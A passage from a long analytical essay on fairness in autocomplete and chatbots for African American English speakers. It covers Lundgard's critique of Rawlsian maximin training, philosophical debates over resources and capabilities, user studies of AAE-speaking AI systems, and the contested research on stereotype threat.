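Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged "a slight mismatch" between their training loss and people's satisfaction. The loss gave no extra credit for the words that workers most wanted completed. The paper therefore contained some evidence that accuracy and benefit differ, although here the difference seems to have favoured the robust method.

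### Lundgard's argument

Hashimoto and colleagues said they would not try to settle whether Rawls was right, and left the search for a suitable philosophical framework to future work. Lundgard took up the question by comparing accuracy with the goods Rawls wanted to distribute.

The argument starts from the premise that machine learning researchers treat accuracy as a resource, which here means anything people can possess or use, including immaterial things such as opportunities. People don't possess an error rate the way they possess money, and Lundgard concedes that it is "not entirely clear" whether accuracy counts. But researchers speak of allocating accuracy, and a group's share of it can affect how well its members live. Lundgard claims only that accuracy resembles a resource in two ways.

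Accuracy is a single number, and it is a means to an end, such as an enjoyable conversation.

Lundgard then applies two criteria for a measure of justice. The publicity criterion requires that people be able to read and check the information they need to claim injustice. Otherwise, institutions could hide behind a measure that nobody understands. Accuracy does well on this criterion because it is a single number. The sensitivity criterion requires the measure to account for differences in people and their social circumstances that affect what they get out of a resource. The same correct suggestion might help one person and insult another, so accuracy does badly on this criterion.

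Lundgard's other case study, on online job tests, shows the failure most clearly. A recruitment site might try to be fair by sending more of these tests to disabled applicants. But many of the tests do not work with screen readers, which turn web pages into speech or braille for blind users. Blind applicants would receive more tests and still be unable to complete them. The number of tests an applicant receives, though easy to check, is therefore a poor measure of their chance of getting a job.

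Lundgard thinks more accurate autocomplete could help or harm AAE speakers. Messaging apps often mark AAE words as misspelled, so speakers might welcome a keyboard that recognises their words. But some scholars call varieties like AAE "resistance vernaculars", because people use them partly to defy dominant norms and express solidarity. A speaker who values AAE for that reason might feel a company's software was appropriating it. They might also see the predicted words as a stereotype, which Lundgard suggests could produce stereotype threat.

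One reply is to keep the measure and change the rule, for example by giving disabled people extra resources. Lundgard answers that extra resources may not be enough to overcome a barrier, and that they can demean people by treating disability as a loss to be compensated with money. Changing the rule would help even less with autocomplete, because if some AAE speakers dislike having their dialect predicted, more accurate predictions will not make them better off.

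Lundgard adds that Rawls's primary goods are much broader than accuracy. If even these goods leave out things that matter to justice, as the philosophers argue, the same objection should apply with more force to a single statistic. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the philosophers are right about Rawls.

### The case against measuring resources

In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) objected that Rawls measured the primary goods people have and ignored what those goods do for them. His main example is a disabled person who has the same income as everyone else but needs to spend more of it to get around. Under the difference principle, the disability gives this person no claim to a larger income. Rawls had set such cases aside, saying that they could distract moral judgment by arousing pity. Sen replied that the problem was much wider and that judging advantage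 by primary goods alone "leads to a partially blind morality", because people's needs also vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

Sen proposed measuring basic capabilities instead, meaning whether a person can do certain things, such as move about, get enough to eat and take part in the life of the community. People differ in how well they can convert goods into capabilities, so equal goods can leave them with unequal capabilities. Equal accuracy can likewise leave people with unequal capabilities. Two keyboards may predict their users' words equally well, but if employers or teachers look down on what one user writes, that user gains less from being able to write it quickly.

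The autocomplete survey asked people how satisfied they were. Sen thought that measuring satisfaction had its own defect. A disabled person who is cheerful or expects little may be as content as anyone else, and a measure of contentment would then show no need for help. Similarly, people whose phones have always corrected their dialect may rate a keyboard highly even if it still does so, only less often.

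Satisfaction can also mislead in the opposite direction. Sen noted that maximising the lowest satisfaction would give people who need champagne and caviar to be happy a claim to more income than people content with a sandwich and beer, and he credited Rawls's approach with avoiding this awkward result. Similarly, a developer who applied maximin to satisfaction ratings would give most attention to the users who were hardest to please, a problem that accuracy at least avoids because it does not depend on how readily people complain.

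Sen noted that one could still apply the maximin rule to capabilities, so his objection is compatible with it. He also described a serious problem in measuring capabilities, which is how to combine several of them into one index, and said that the weights would have to depend on a society's own conventions.

Elizabeth Anderson defends capabilities on further grounds in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (2012). Lundgard quotes her argument that some structural and psychological injustices are "neither constituted nor remediated by distributions of resources". Lundgard's examples from her work include segregation, stigma, shunning and discourse inequality. Stigma lies in how others regard a person, so it may remain even when that person has as much money as everyone else.

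The claim fits discourse inequality fairly well. If an interviewer distrusts applicants who speak AAE, a better keyboard will not change the interviewer's mind. But keyboards are also part of how people communicate, and a keyboard that stops marking AAE words as errors removes a small part of the inequality.

Lundgard partly accepts this point, citing the philosopher Nancy Fraser's view that justice requires both redistribution and recognition. Installing a wheelchair ramp costs money, and it is also a way of acknowledging that wheelchair users belong in the building. Improving predictions for AAE might likewise save speakers effort and be a way of recognizing their words as real words, though it is for the speakers to judge whether they see it that way.

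### The case for a public standard

Rawls's defenders, known as resourcists, mostly agree that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, but they doubt that a society could run its institutions on a measure that tracked all these differences. Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, argues that the choice of measure cannot be separated from the rest of a theory of justice. He argues that we should choose the approach that yields the best public criterion for judging institutions, and he thinks that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has produced a workable one.

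Pogge illustrates the problem with pay. A worker's output depends on hours, effort and natural ability. Nobody could apply the principle that pay should reward hours and effort but not natural ability, however attractive it may be on the grounds that people don't choose their natural ability. If a worker produces $20 worth of goods an hour, other people cannot tell whether the worker is capable of $40 and working at half capacity, or capable of $100 and working at a fifth. Workers would also have a reason to exaggerate their effort.

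A keyboard's records have a similar gap. They can show that a user did not choose a suggested word, but not whether the word was wrong or the user found it presumptuous. To find out, the developer would have to ask the user, and might also need to know the user's race or dialect. Lundgard acknowledges that sensitive measures can require a lot of information, some of it private. The robust method was appealing partly because it needed no such information.

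Resourcists also point out that applying the difference principle requires identifying the worst-off. According to Crooked Timber's review *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum regards capabilities as incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale. A measure that combined them would therefore give no clear ranking, which in her view is why Rawls kept to income and wealth. Pogge agrees that the principle needs a complete ranking but sees this as a reason to use resources as the measure.

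Suppose a keyboard predicts 30% of one group's words correctly, and 2% of the group find its suggestions insulting. For a second group, the figures are 40% and 15%. The first group gets less accurate predictions, but a larger share of the second group feels insulted. Applying maximin requires identifying the worse-off group, so someone must first decide how many missed words are as bad as one insult.

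Lundgard also quotes Pogge as saying that the difference principle needs an interval ranking, which shows how far apart people are as well as who is ahead. Maximin strictly requires only the order. As Sen explains, a rule that looks only at the worst-off prefers welfare levels of 3 and 2 to levels of 10 and 1, just as it prefers them to levels of 4 and 1. Training a model requires more than the order, because the software uses the sizes of the losses to adjust the parameters. Researchers who turn Rawls's rule into an algorithm therefore have an even stronger reason than Rawls had to choose something they can express as a number.

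Capability theorists have replies. The Diversity Reading List, an online guide to philosophical texts, summarises Anderson's essay as arguing that capabilities are objective enough to serve as a public criterion and can guide the delivery of health care and education. Lundgard is more cautious, and a table comparing the approaches gives capability measures a "Yes?" for publicity. Lundgard would accept somewhat less precision for a better measure, and hopes that choosing the measure democratically would make up for the loss.

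In *Capabilities versus Resources*, Kelleher (2013) argues that resourcists ask for too much precision. No sharp line separates the risk a sober driver imposes on other people from the risk a drunk driver imposes, yet few people doubt that laws against drunk driving are a matter of justice. A measure of how AAE speakers experience a keyboard could be similarly rough and still be useful.

It is also easy to overstate how publicly checkable accuracy is. Anyone can check a model's error rates on a public test set with group labels, but Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for services without such labels. To make the maximin claim publicly checkable there, the developer would have to collect the labels that the method was meant to do without.

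### Is it a flaw to measure a means?

According to Lundgard, one of the main reasons accuracy is insensitive is that it is only a means. Kelleher defends a version of the capability approach but rejects the general assumption that justice should distribute ends instead of means.

The counterexample, adapted from one of Sen's, involves three children who have spent months making a flute together. Only one can play it, and another has no other toys. Sharing the flute equally seems fair because they all helped to make it, even though having a flute is not valuable in itself and the child who can play will get more out of each turn. So people sometimes seem to have a claim to a fair share of a means, whatever they can do with it.

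The example suggests why resourcists focus on goods. On their view, people who cooperate have a claim to a fair share of what they produce together. Other moral duties, such as duties of humanity, may require helping people who get less out of their share, but resourcists do not count this help as part of distributive justice. Kelleher replies that joint production can explain some claims of justice without ruling out others.

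The flute example suits a keyboard well in one respect. Companies train autocomplete systems on what users type, so AAE speakers may have helped to make the product and could reasonably complain if it worked badly for them, without having to show that accuracy is valuable in itself. But the complaint assumes that they want what the product offers, just as the case for giving three children equal time with a flute assumes that they like music.

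Lundgard's argument therefore needs only the claim that accuracy is an unreliable means in the case at hand, not the general claim that only ends matter. The job tests meet this condition because the barrier is known and a blind applicant can demonstrate it. For autocomplete, someone would have to show that many AAE speakers benefit little from better predictions or dislike them.

### How much the objection establishes

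The argument does show that greater accuracy does not always benefit people. Besides the job tests, Lundgard mentions face recognition, where better accuracy for minorities can make it easier for the state to watch and police them. Lower accuracy is no remedy, since a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. But a developer who reported only that the worst group's error rate had fallen would leave out much of what members of that group need to know.

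The claim about stereotype threat is a conjecture unsupported by data. Stereotype threat is a hypothesis about performance, and it is not obvious what performance would suffer when someone texts a friend. The objection does not depend on this effect, because an accurate suggestion could be insulting without causing stereotype threat.

Lundgard also fails to compare maximin with average-loss training. In the experiment, the alternative to the robust keyboard was one trained to minimize average loss, which gave less weight to the users it served badly. When AAE is rare in the training data, that keyboard will tend to offer AAE speakers SAE words they did not intend to use. Lundgard counts it as a harm when apps mark AAE words as misspelled, and a keyboard that keeps suggesting SAE words instead has a similar fault. The average-loss keyboard can also produce stereotyped suggestions, since it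 was trained on the same tweets as the robust one.

Suppose that maximin gives an AAE speaker ten more correct suggestions a day than average-loss training would, and that two of the ten are unwelcome because they feel like a stereotype. With eight welcome suggestions and two unwelcome ones, the speaker is worse off under maximin only if each unwelcome suggestion does more than four times as much harm as a welcome one does good.

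That is quite possible, because an insult may bother someone long after they have forgotten a few saved keystrokes, but it may also be that almost nobody minds. Lundgard gives no estimate of how common unwelcome suggestions are or how much they hurt, and neither does the autocomplete experiment. The evidence so far supports the claim that maximin training on accuracy can leave some harms unchanged, but whether it causes new ones remains open.

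Lundgard concludes that the researchers misapplied Rawls's theory, partly because they used the difference principle without the principles that come before it.

In a better experiment, researchers would recruit people who speak AAE and let them write their own messages with both kinds of keyboard. They would ask participants whether any suggestions had offended them, as well as whether the suggestions had helped. They would also need to report the distribution of answers, because an average rating of 4.0 could mean that everyone gave a 4, or that three-quarters of users gave a 5 and the rest gave a 1.

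## What Black Americans want from systems that use African American English

In 2020, Lundgard left open whether AAE speakers want systems to predict their dialect more accurately. Researchers have since asked AAE speakers and other Black Americans what they think of systems that use AAE. In studies from 2025 and 2026, participants often preferred SAE. But most of them were judging chatbots that spoke to them in AAE, which the 2018 autocomplete system did not do.

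A system can understand AAE, predict the user's own AAE, or address the user in AAE. A dictation app understands AAE if it transcribes "she be working" correctly, and so, in a loose sense, does a spellchecker that leaves the sentence alone. A keyboard predicts AAE when it suggests "be" after "she". A chatbot addresses the user in AAE when it uses the dialect to answer a question about opening hours.

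People separate these abilities without much thought. Someone may understand a neighbour's dialect perfectly and still know not to imitate it. Developers can likewise build a chatbot that reads AAE and replies in SAE. Training separates the abilities less neatly. A language model writes its replies by predicting words, so training it on more AAE may improve all three at once.

### Assistants that reply in AAE

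Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *Not Like Us, Hunty*. They recruited 498 Black Americans online who said they understood AAE well and used it often. Each participant watched two short videos that test attention, then answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant offered help in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other. For each question, participants could use its response or work out the answer themselves.

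The researchers used prewritten phrases rather than a live chatbot. They had GPT-4 translate stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" into AAE and kept those that at least four out of five checkers identified as AAE. They also hid the suggested answers, so participants could judge the assistant only by its manner.

Participants relied on the SAE assistant slightly more than on the AAE one. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It was 0.12 for reliance, 0.19 for trust, 0.20 for satisfaction and 0.21 for frustration, all in favour of SAE. These effects are small. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that a random rating of the SAE assistant would be better than a random rating of the AAE one about 56% of the time. The two assistants did not differ detectably in social presence, the feeling of being connected to someone.

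When participants had to choose between the assistants, the gap was larger (d = 0.44). If this figure comes from a simple either-or choice, roughly 60–70% of people chose SAE and a large minority preferred AAE. One of that minority wrote that "her answers felt more like me talking".

Two features of the design may have made the AAE assistant less likeable. The checkers judged which variety each phrase belonged to, not whether anyone would say it, and exaggerated phrases are the easiest to identify. The researchers also excluded from the statistics about a fifth of the participants, who had not recognised the assistant's language as AAE, so the results describe only people who found the AAE conspicuous.

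Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, varied how much AAE a chatbot used. They took 100 existing dialogues from settings such as health care, education and customer service, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. The raters were university students who had grown up around AAE and still used it often. The 12 who read the text versions gave the SAE chatbot the best average score on every trait, with its largest leads on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Light and medium AAE seemed about as inoffensive as SAE, while heavy AAE did worst.

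The results differed for speech. The researchers generated a voice from a clip of an interview with an African American speaker, and eight raters listened to the dialogues. The chatbot that combined this voice with SAE wording did best. Raters scored it higher than a chatbot with the same words in a Standard American voice on traits including ease of communication, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage. They also rated light AAE wording in the African American voice above that baseline on warmth and similarity, but again gave heavy AAE low scores. The gains were modest, and eight students at one university are too few to support firm conclusions.

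In both studies, the human side of the conversation was in SAE. Finch and colleagues rewrote only the chatbot's lines, and the video questions in the other experiment were in SAE for everyone. Participants may have reacted partly to the mismatch, since a shop assistant who answered a customer's SAE in AAE might also seem odd. Neither study shows how people would feel about a chatbot that replied in AAE to messages they had written in AAE.

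Evidence from AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners, is less direct. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users of these chatbots, five of whom were Black (including one who identified as both Black and White). Each participant chose a race and gender for a companion and talked to two versions of it. The researchers instructed one version to act out its race and mention it, and the other to behave as a character with no specified race. Participants did not know which was which, and the vast majority preferred the version with no specified race. Some thought that this version also played the chosen race better.

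The instructions specified a race but not AAE, so the interviews don't show what people think of the dialect. They suggest that people can dislike how a companion portrays a race even when they chose that race themselves. Participants also disagreed about what counted as a fair portrayal. One Black participant objected that a Black companion's answers undermined what he saw as Black people's readiness to defend themselves.

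Wang and colleagues also had three models fill in a questionnaire about aggression while playing people of different races. Scores could range from 29 to 145. Ministral-14B scored about 21 points higher when playing a Black man than when playing an otherwise identical White man, largely because it gave White characters unusually low scores. The gap was about 8 points in Qwen 3.5-9B, and GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. A reply in perfect SAE can therefore contain a stereotype if the system has been told the character's race.

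### Tools that read and complete the user's own words

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) come closest to Lundgard's question in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, which surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. Some scenarios involved a system that addresses the user, such as an AI assistant, customer-service bot or teaching avatar. Others involved autocomplete for emails and text messages, which predicts the user's own words. For each scenario, respondents could choose SAE always, AAE always, automatic matching of the user's variety, a switch between the two, or no preference.

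Most respondents wanted either Standard American English (SAE) or a way to switch between dialects. For autocomplete, the same respondents favoured SAE in email but found automatic dialect matching more acceptable in text messages. Someone may want a keyboard to suggest African American English (AAE) when they text a friend and SAE when they write to a manager, so there is no single answer to whether AAE speakers want their dialect predicted.

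The popularity of a switch in the survey is weak evidence of how many people would turn AAE on. Respondents were imagining these systems rather than using them, and they had to be familiar with AAE but did not have to speak it. People who would never use the switch could also easily approve of it, since it would not affect them.

A small study gives a better idea of how such tools feel to use. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them write. The participants were aged 18 to 44 and mostly had degrees, and the lead researcher recruited them partly through social media and group chats. They are not a representative sample, but unlike the workers in the 2018 experiment, they were writing in their own words.

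Each participant spent three minutes typing gossip as if texting a best friend and discussed how Google Docs had marked the text. The marks show how well the software could interpret it. An interviewer then pasted the story into ChatGPT and asked it to continue for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular. ChatGPT was predicting the user's own AAE, but at much greater length than a tool that suggests the next word.

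Participants often complained that software failed to recognize their words or names. They said that autocorrect changed their words when they texted friends, sometimes so much that the message made no sense. Several disliked the red lines under names common among Black people. One man took the line under his middle name as a sign that the developers had not considered Black users. These complaints support the case for better accuracy, since software that recognized the words and names would not have changed or marked them.

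Reactions to ChatGPT's continuation were more mixed. One participant gave it an "A for effort" but said it didn't sound like her. Another called it "almost disrespectful" for ChatGPT to continue what she was saying. She felt it was making assumptions about her and compared its language to films from the 1970s. She still thought AI should understand AAE and perhaps communicate in it, as long as it avoided stereotypes. Others liked the idea of a tool that could write AAE.

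Her reaction is close to the one Lundgard predicted, so at least one real case now supports the conjecture. But she was judging ten sentences of imitation that she also considered inaccurate. A keyboard that suggests "be" after "she" implies much less about the writer, who can ignore the suggestion. It may still annoy people, but nobody can infer how much from their reactions to a chatbot that finishes their story.

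### Imitation that overshoots

The simplest explanation for the preference for SAE is that models imitate AAE poorly. Sandoval and colleagues tested how well models wrote AAE by giving them the start of a real interview answer or tweet and asking them to continue it. They included a few examples of real AAE in the prompt, because without them models often refused or drifted off the subject. Then 228 Black Americans judged both the models' continuations and the real ones, without knowing which was which.

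The annotators rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for whether a continuation contained features of AAE and whether it sounded like someone mocking the way some Black Americans speak.

| Source of the continuation | AAE features, interviews | AAE features, tweets | Mocking, interviews | Mocking, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
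| Original speaker or writer | 0.18 | −0.57 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 0.99 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.74 | −0.20 |

All three models scored higher for AAE features than the real speakers did, although Mixtral's lead on the interviews was not statistically significant. The researchers treat the results as good news because annotators mostly found the models' AAE authentic and inoffensive, which is a fair reading of the averages. But a caricature would also exaggerate AAE features, and the researchers acknowledge that some speakers might find the extra features excessive.

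Some results were also worse than the averages suggest. Mixtral continued one interview with "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate" and respelled many other words the same way. An annotator agreed as strongly as possible that it sounded like mockery. Llama's average score on tweets leaned slightly toward mockery.

Finch and colleagues found a similar problem with respelling. They think raters liked heavy AAE least because of its phonetic spellings, which averaged more than three per turn and were the main difference from the lighter versions. A writer of AAE may well use "be" for a habitual action without respelling every word to show an accent.

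This kind of exaggeration is inaccurate. If real speakers use a feature once in ten sentences and a model uses it in every sentence, the model is predicting their speech badly. Training it to match real AAE more closely should therefore reduce the caricature. If this explanation is right, the preference for SAE is partly a reason to build better AAE models. These results come from models released by 2024, so newer ones may already do better.

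However, the table also shows that annotators, on average, disagreed that the real tweets contained AAE features, even though the tweets came from a collection of AAE. Short fragments of any dialect may lack distinctive features, and the tweets in the 2018 experiment may have the same weakness as test data. If so, predicting them well does not show that a keyboard handles what speakers themselves recognise as AAE.

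### Formality, distrust and past penalties

Better imitation would not help much if people consider AAE wrong for the task. In the video experiment, participants were taking a quiz, and they often praised the SAE assistant as formal or easy to understand. Sandoval and colleagues' respondents made a similar distinction between work email and texting. The success of the African American voice with SAE wording also fits this explanation, because many Black professionals speak that way at work.

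The formality of a quiz cannot fully explain the preference for SAE, because users of Queer slang did not share that preference. Basoah and colleagues ran the same experiment with 487 of them, comparing an assistant that used the slang with one that used SAE. Participants felt more social presence with the slang assistant, and one wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" They found the SAE assistant less frustrating but showed no overall preference (d = 0.009).

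The researchers suggest that people often learn AAE at home as a first language but usually pick up Queer slang later. An imitation of the language someone's family speaks might feel more intrusive. But the two groups also read different phrases, and the AAE ones may just have been worse.

Some people distrust the companies whose systems imitate African American English. One participant in the experiment wrote that they didn't like "the idea of AI using such language", especially if the programmer wasn't Black. In the interviews about writing tools, the participant who had called ChatGPT's continuation almost disrespectful said she would feel comfortable with a system whose creator or consultants came from her community. Another suspected that companies think of people of colour only afterwards, to avoid an uproar.

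If people dislike these systems mainly because they distrust the makers, greater accuracy could increase the dislike. A good imitation of AAE might feel more like the appropriation Lundgard described than a clumsy one that is easy to dismiss. Researchers could test the role of distrust by showing everyone the same AAE text and telling half of them that Black developers had made the system. None of these five studies did so, and it is hard to tell from open comments how much of the dislike concerns the maker rather than the language.

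Past discrimination may also have shaped what people ask for. AAE speakers have long faced it at school and at work, and some language models are biased against the dialect too. Several interview participants valued tools that moved their professional writing towards SAE. One hoped that a text generator could help people get past automated screening of job applications. In the video experiment, a participant complained that the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English", a view of AAE that linguists reject.

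Finch and colleagues make a milder version of the same point. AAE may seem wrong from a machine simply because nearly all the technology people have used uses SAE, and preferences might change with exposure. Nobody in these studies used an AAE system long enough to find out.

Sen's warning about people who expect little applies here too, but overriding the preference would still be a mistake. Someone writing a job application has good reason to want SAE as long as employers penalise AAE, and a keyboard that suggested AAE anyway would put the applicant at a disadvantage for the sake of the developer's principles. But developers should not take this preference as proof that AAE speakers are content with software that misunderstands them.

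These explanations are compatible, and each is probably true of some people. The evidence for poor imitation seems strongest to the extent that annotators measured it directly, while the evidence for distrust and past penalties comes mostly from comments.

### Which kinds of accuracy to raise by default

There is a strong case for making systems understand AAE more accurately. The participants who objected to systems imitating AAE still wanted software to recognise their words and names. Maximin training on the error rates of a speech recogniser or a spellchecker would therefore address a complaint that Black users make, without requiring the system to write in AAE.

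Text prediction depends more on context. A keyboard trained on tweets would have learned mostly informal writing, and its average error rate can hide how it performs on other kinds. Suppose that AAE speakers write four text messages for every email of the same length. A new model raises the share of correctly predicted words from 30% to 40% in texts but lowers it from 40% to 35% in emails. Overall accuracy rises from 32% to 39%, so a developer who looked only at the group's average would call this an improvement. But the extra mistakes are in emails, where an unwanted AAE suggestion that goes unnoticed could harm the writer most.

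Measuring texts and emails separately would reveal this loss, but it would not cover cases where people want help writing differently from how they would on their own. If someone drafts an email in AAE and wants to send it in SAE, the most accurate prediction of their next word is not the most useful one. A sensible default would be for a keyboard to stop correcting AAE, suggest it in informal messages once the user has started writing it, and let the user turn those suggestions off. The survey gives some support for this default in text messages, although none of its respondents tried such a keyboard.

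SAE is the safer default for chatbots that address the user. A third or more of AAE speakers may like replies in AAE, and they would have to find a setting or ask for it, which is a real but small inconvenience. A default of AAE would impose the dialect on a majority who prefer SAE. It would also require the system to infer who speaks AAE, and a wrong inference from a name or a photograph would itself be a stereotype.

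## Stereotype threat and other psychological effects

Lundgard conjectures that a keyboard could cause stereotype threat by predicting someone's dialect. This conjecture depends on a hypothesis that psychologists have studied since 1995, and they disagree about how much of it the evidence supports.

### The hypothesis

Steele and Aronson (1995) introduced the idea of stereotype threat in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*. They argued that, unlike white students, Black students taking an intellectual test may fear that a bad score will seem to confirm a stereotype about Black people's intelligence.

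The hypothesis is that a cue in the situation brings the stereotype to mind and makes the person worry about confirming it. The worry would then take up attention and working memory (the small amount of information someone can hold in mind at once), leaving less for the questions and lowering the score. According to FORRT's teaching chapter *Stereotype Threat*, this could explain why a hard test might show a larger effect than an easy one.

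Steele (1997) expected stereotype threat mainly in people who identify with the ability in question. Someone who has never cared about mathematics, for example, has little reason to fear a bad mathematics score. Steele wrote that the worry could interfere with activities such as taking a test or giving a classroom presentation.

### The 1995 experiments

In the best-known of Steele and Aronson's four experiments, Black and white college students answered questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The researchers told some students that the questions tested verbal ability, and told the others that the questions were a problem-solving task that would not measure ability.

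The researchers then adjusted the results for the students' earlier scores on the SAT, the college admissions test. After this adjustment, Black students who thought they were taking an ability test did worse than the white students and the Black students in the other condition. When the questions were presented as a problem-solving task, Black and white students had about the same adjusted scores.

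This last result is easy to misread, because an adjusted gap of zero means that the real gap was as large as the SAT scores predicted. *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat as Accounting for Black-White Differences* (Tomeh and Sackett, 2022) gives average SAT scores of 655 for the white students and 603 for the Black students, on a test with a standard deviation of 100. The adjustment compares students with the same SAT scores. Suppose that students get three more correct answers on the new test for every 100 additional SAT points. The white students would then average about 1.6 more correct answers than the Black students even without any threat, and the adjustment would remove this difference.

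Many writers have taken Steele and Aronson's result to mean that the gap between Black and white test-takers' scores disappeared, a mistake Steele and Aronson did not make. Sackett, Hardison and Cullen (2004), in *On Interpreting Stereotype Threat as Accounting for African American–White Differences*, found this mistake in 91% of the journal articles they checked. Tomeh and Sackett found it in 63% of later articles that compared the two groups' results. The mistake matters because Black and white Americans' average scores on cognitive tests differ by about one standard deviation, and a reader who believed that changing a test's instructions could remove this gap might see little need to spend money on schools.

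The adjustment also depends on statistical assumptions, which Wicherts (2005) discussed in *Stereotype Threat Research and the Assumptions Underlying Analysis of Covariance*. For example, it assumes that the SAT measures ability equally well in both groups. If stereotype threat had already lowered the Black students' SAT scores, a Black student and a white student with the same score might have differed in ability.

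In another of the experiments, Steele and Aronson found that bringing the stereotype to mind could lower Black students' scores even when nobody had described the test as a measure of ability. This result is more relevant to software, because few programs are presented as intelligence tests but many require users to answer a question about their race.

### Later tests on race

In 2019 Shewach, Sackett and Quint published a meta-analysis that combined the results of more than 200 experiments on adults. Tomeh and Sackett report that people from stereotyped groups in these experiments scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations lower under threat. In experiments that resembled real high-stakes tests, the difference was 0.14, and it shrank further after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones.

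On a test like the SAT, 0.14 standard deviations is 14 points, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. That could decide whether someone is admitted or hired, but it is much smaller than the gap the theory became famous for explaining. The average includes experiments on women as well as on racial minorities.

According to PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small*, blatant cues produced larger stereotype threat effects than subtle ones. For a blatant cue, an experimenter might tell women that they usually do worse than men on the test in front of them, which few real examiners would do. The stakes of a real test are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. In a simulated selection exercise for retail managers by Ployhart, Ziegert and McFarland (2003), the top 15% of students received $20.

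Stricker and Ward avoided this problem by running their experiments during real assessments. Some test-takers answered questions about their race or gender before the test and others did not. Neither question had a significant effect on scores, so the experiments did not reproduce Steele and Aronson's result about salience. Replication Index's *Hidden Figures* (2017), a critical review of the research, notes that Stricker and Ward's article had only 52 citations.

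Other experiments have supported the hypothesis. Brown and Day (2006) gave Black and white students Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test that uses visual patterns. Some students received the standard instructions, some were told it was an IQ test, and some were told it was a set of puzzles that the researchers wanted their opinions on. Brown and Day concluded that stereotype threat could help explain the racial difference in scores.

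Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Stereotypes on Black College Test Scores*, repeated the design of earlier experiments at a historically Black university in the United States. They varied the cue and whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. Neither had a significant effect on the number of correct answers.

This could mean that the effect is small or absent, or that such universities protect their students from it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it took place on one campus and had no comparison group at a mostly white university. Duke Today (2022) reports that Alston hoped for research on whether Black instructors, an inclusive curriculum and a strong community help reduce the threat.

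The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, has been running a much larger test for years. The project, *PSA005*, planned to recruit 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. It uses three procedures meant to increase threat and three meant to reduce it, which should show whether earlier failures came from a weak cue. Coles (2022), in *Using Crowdfunding to Finish the Largest Stereotype Threat Project*, describes Black college students as a hard-to-reach population and asks for donations to complete the work. By December 2024 the team had reached its final analyses, according to an update quoted on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website.

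There is reasonable evidence that some Black students do slightly worse under some kinds of stereotype threat, but little reason to expect a large effect in ordinary tests. Murphy, who has studied the subject for over 20 years, is more confident. *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Murphy, 2026) cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects for race persist over time while those for women's mathematics scores have weakened.

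### Tests on gender

The best replication so far concerns women and mathematics, so it bears only indirectly on race. A 2005 experiment found that women did much worse on a mathematics test when they thought it was meant to measure gender differences. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in eight laboratories with 1,502 participants. The original effect on women was 0.82 standard deviations, in a sample of 45. Among the 822 women in the replication, it was 0.006, which is practically zero.

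The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. This rules out an effect close to the size of the original, but only just allows one as small as the meta-analysis found under realistic conditions.

Murphy argues that many failed replications of stereotype threat did not meet the theory's requirements. The situation must make people worry about confirming a stereotype, the result must matter to their future or identity, and the test must be hard enough to push the limits of their ability. Murphy adds that society has changed since the 1990s, partly because of this research, so the cues used in older experiments may no longer trigger that worry.

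These explanations are plausible, but researchers can offer them after almost any null result. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* (2026), a commentary on the replication, asks the theory's supporters to specify in advance when a stereotype should impair performance. Likewise, a critic who says a chatbot causes stereotype threat should be able to say in advance which users would do worse, and on which tasks.

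### What could be a cue in an AI system?

Texting a friend does not meet Murphy's conditions, because the task is easy, nobody is scoring it, and a clumsy message is unlikely to affect the writer's future. A keyboard's suggestions could matter more in a timed essay. AAE speakers know that many people treat their dialect as bad English, and a keyboard that suggests "be" after "she" might remind a student of this while someone is judging their English. But this cue is subtle, and subtle cues have had weaker effects in experiments.

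Speech recognition provides a more obvious cue. An automated job interview might begin with a notice that the system will assess the applicant's communication skills. If the system then replies "I didn't understand what you said", a Black applicant may suspect that it has trouble with the way they speak and worry about how they sound for the rest of the interview. A question about race on the application form would probably have a smaller effect, given Stricker and Ward's results.

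Tutoring systems could affect learning as well as test scores. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Expanding the Research on Stereotype Threat* (2011) describes a Stanford experiment in which students learned the meanings of 24 obscure words. The researchers told one group that the study was about how well people from different backgrounds learn, and told the other only that it was about learning styles. In an informal quiz one to two weeks later, Black students from the first group scored 50% lower than those from the second. This effect is much larger than those in the meta-analysis, and it needs a large replication before anyone designs a tutor around it.

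Stereotypes can also raise the scores of people outside the stereotyped group. *Stereotype lift and stereotype threat effects* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that these people score 0.24 standard deviations higher when the stereotype is present. This would directly harm the stereotyped group in job screening, where applicants compete for the same places, but not in a tutoring app.

### Other kinds of psychological harm

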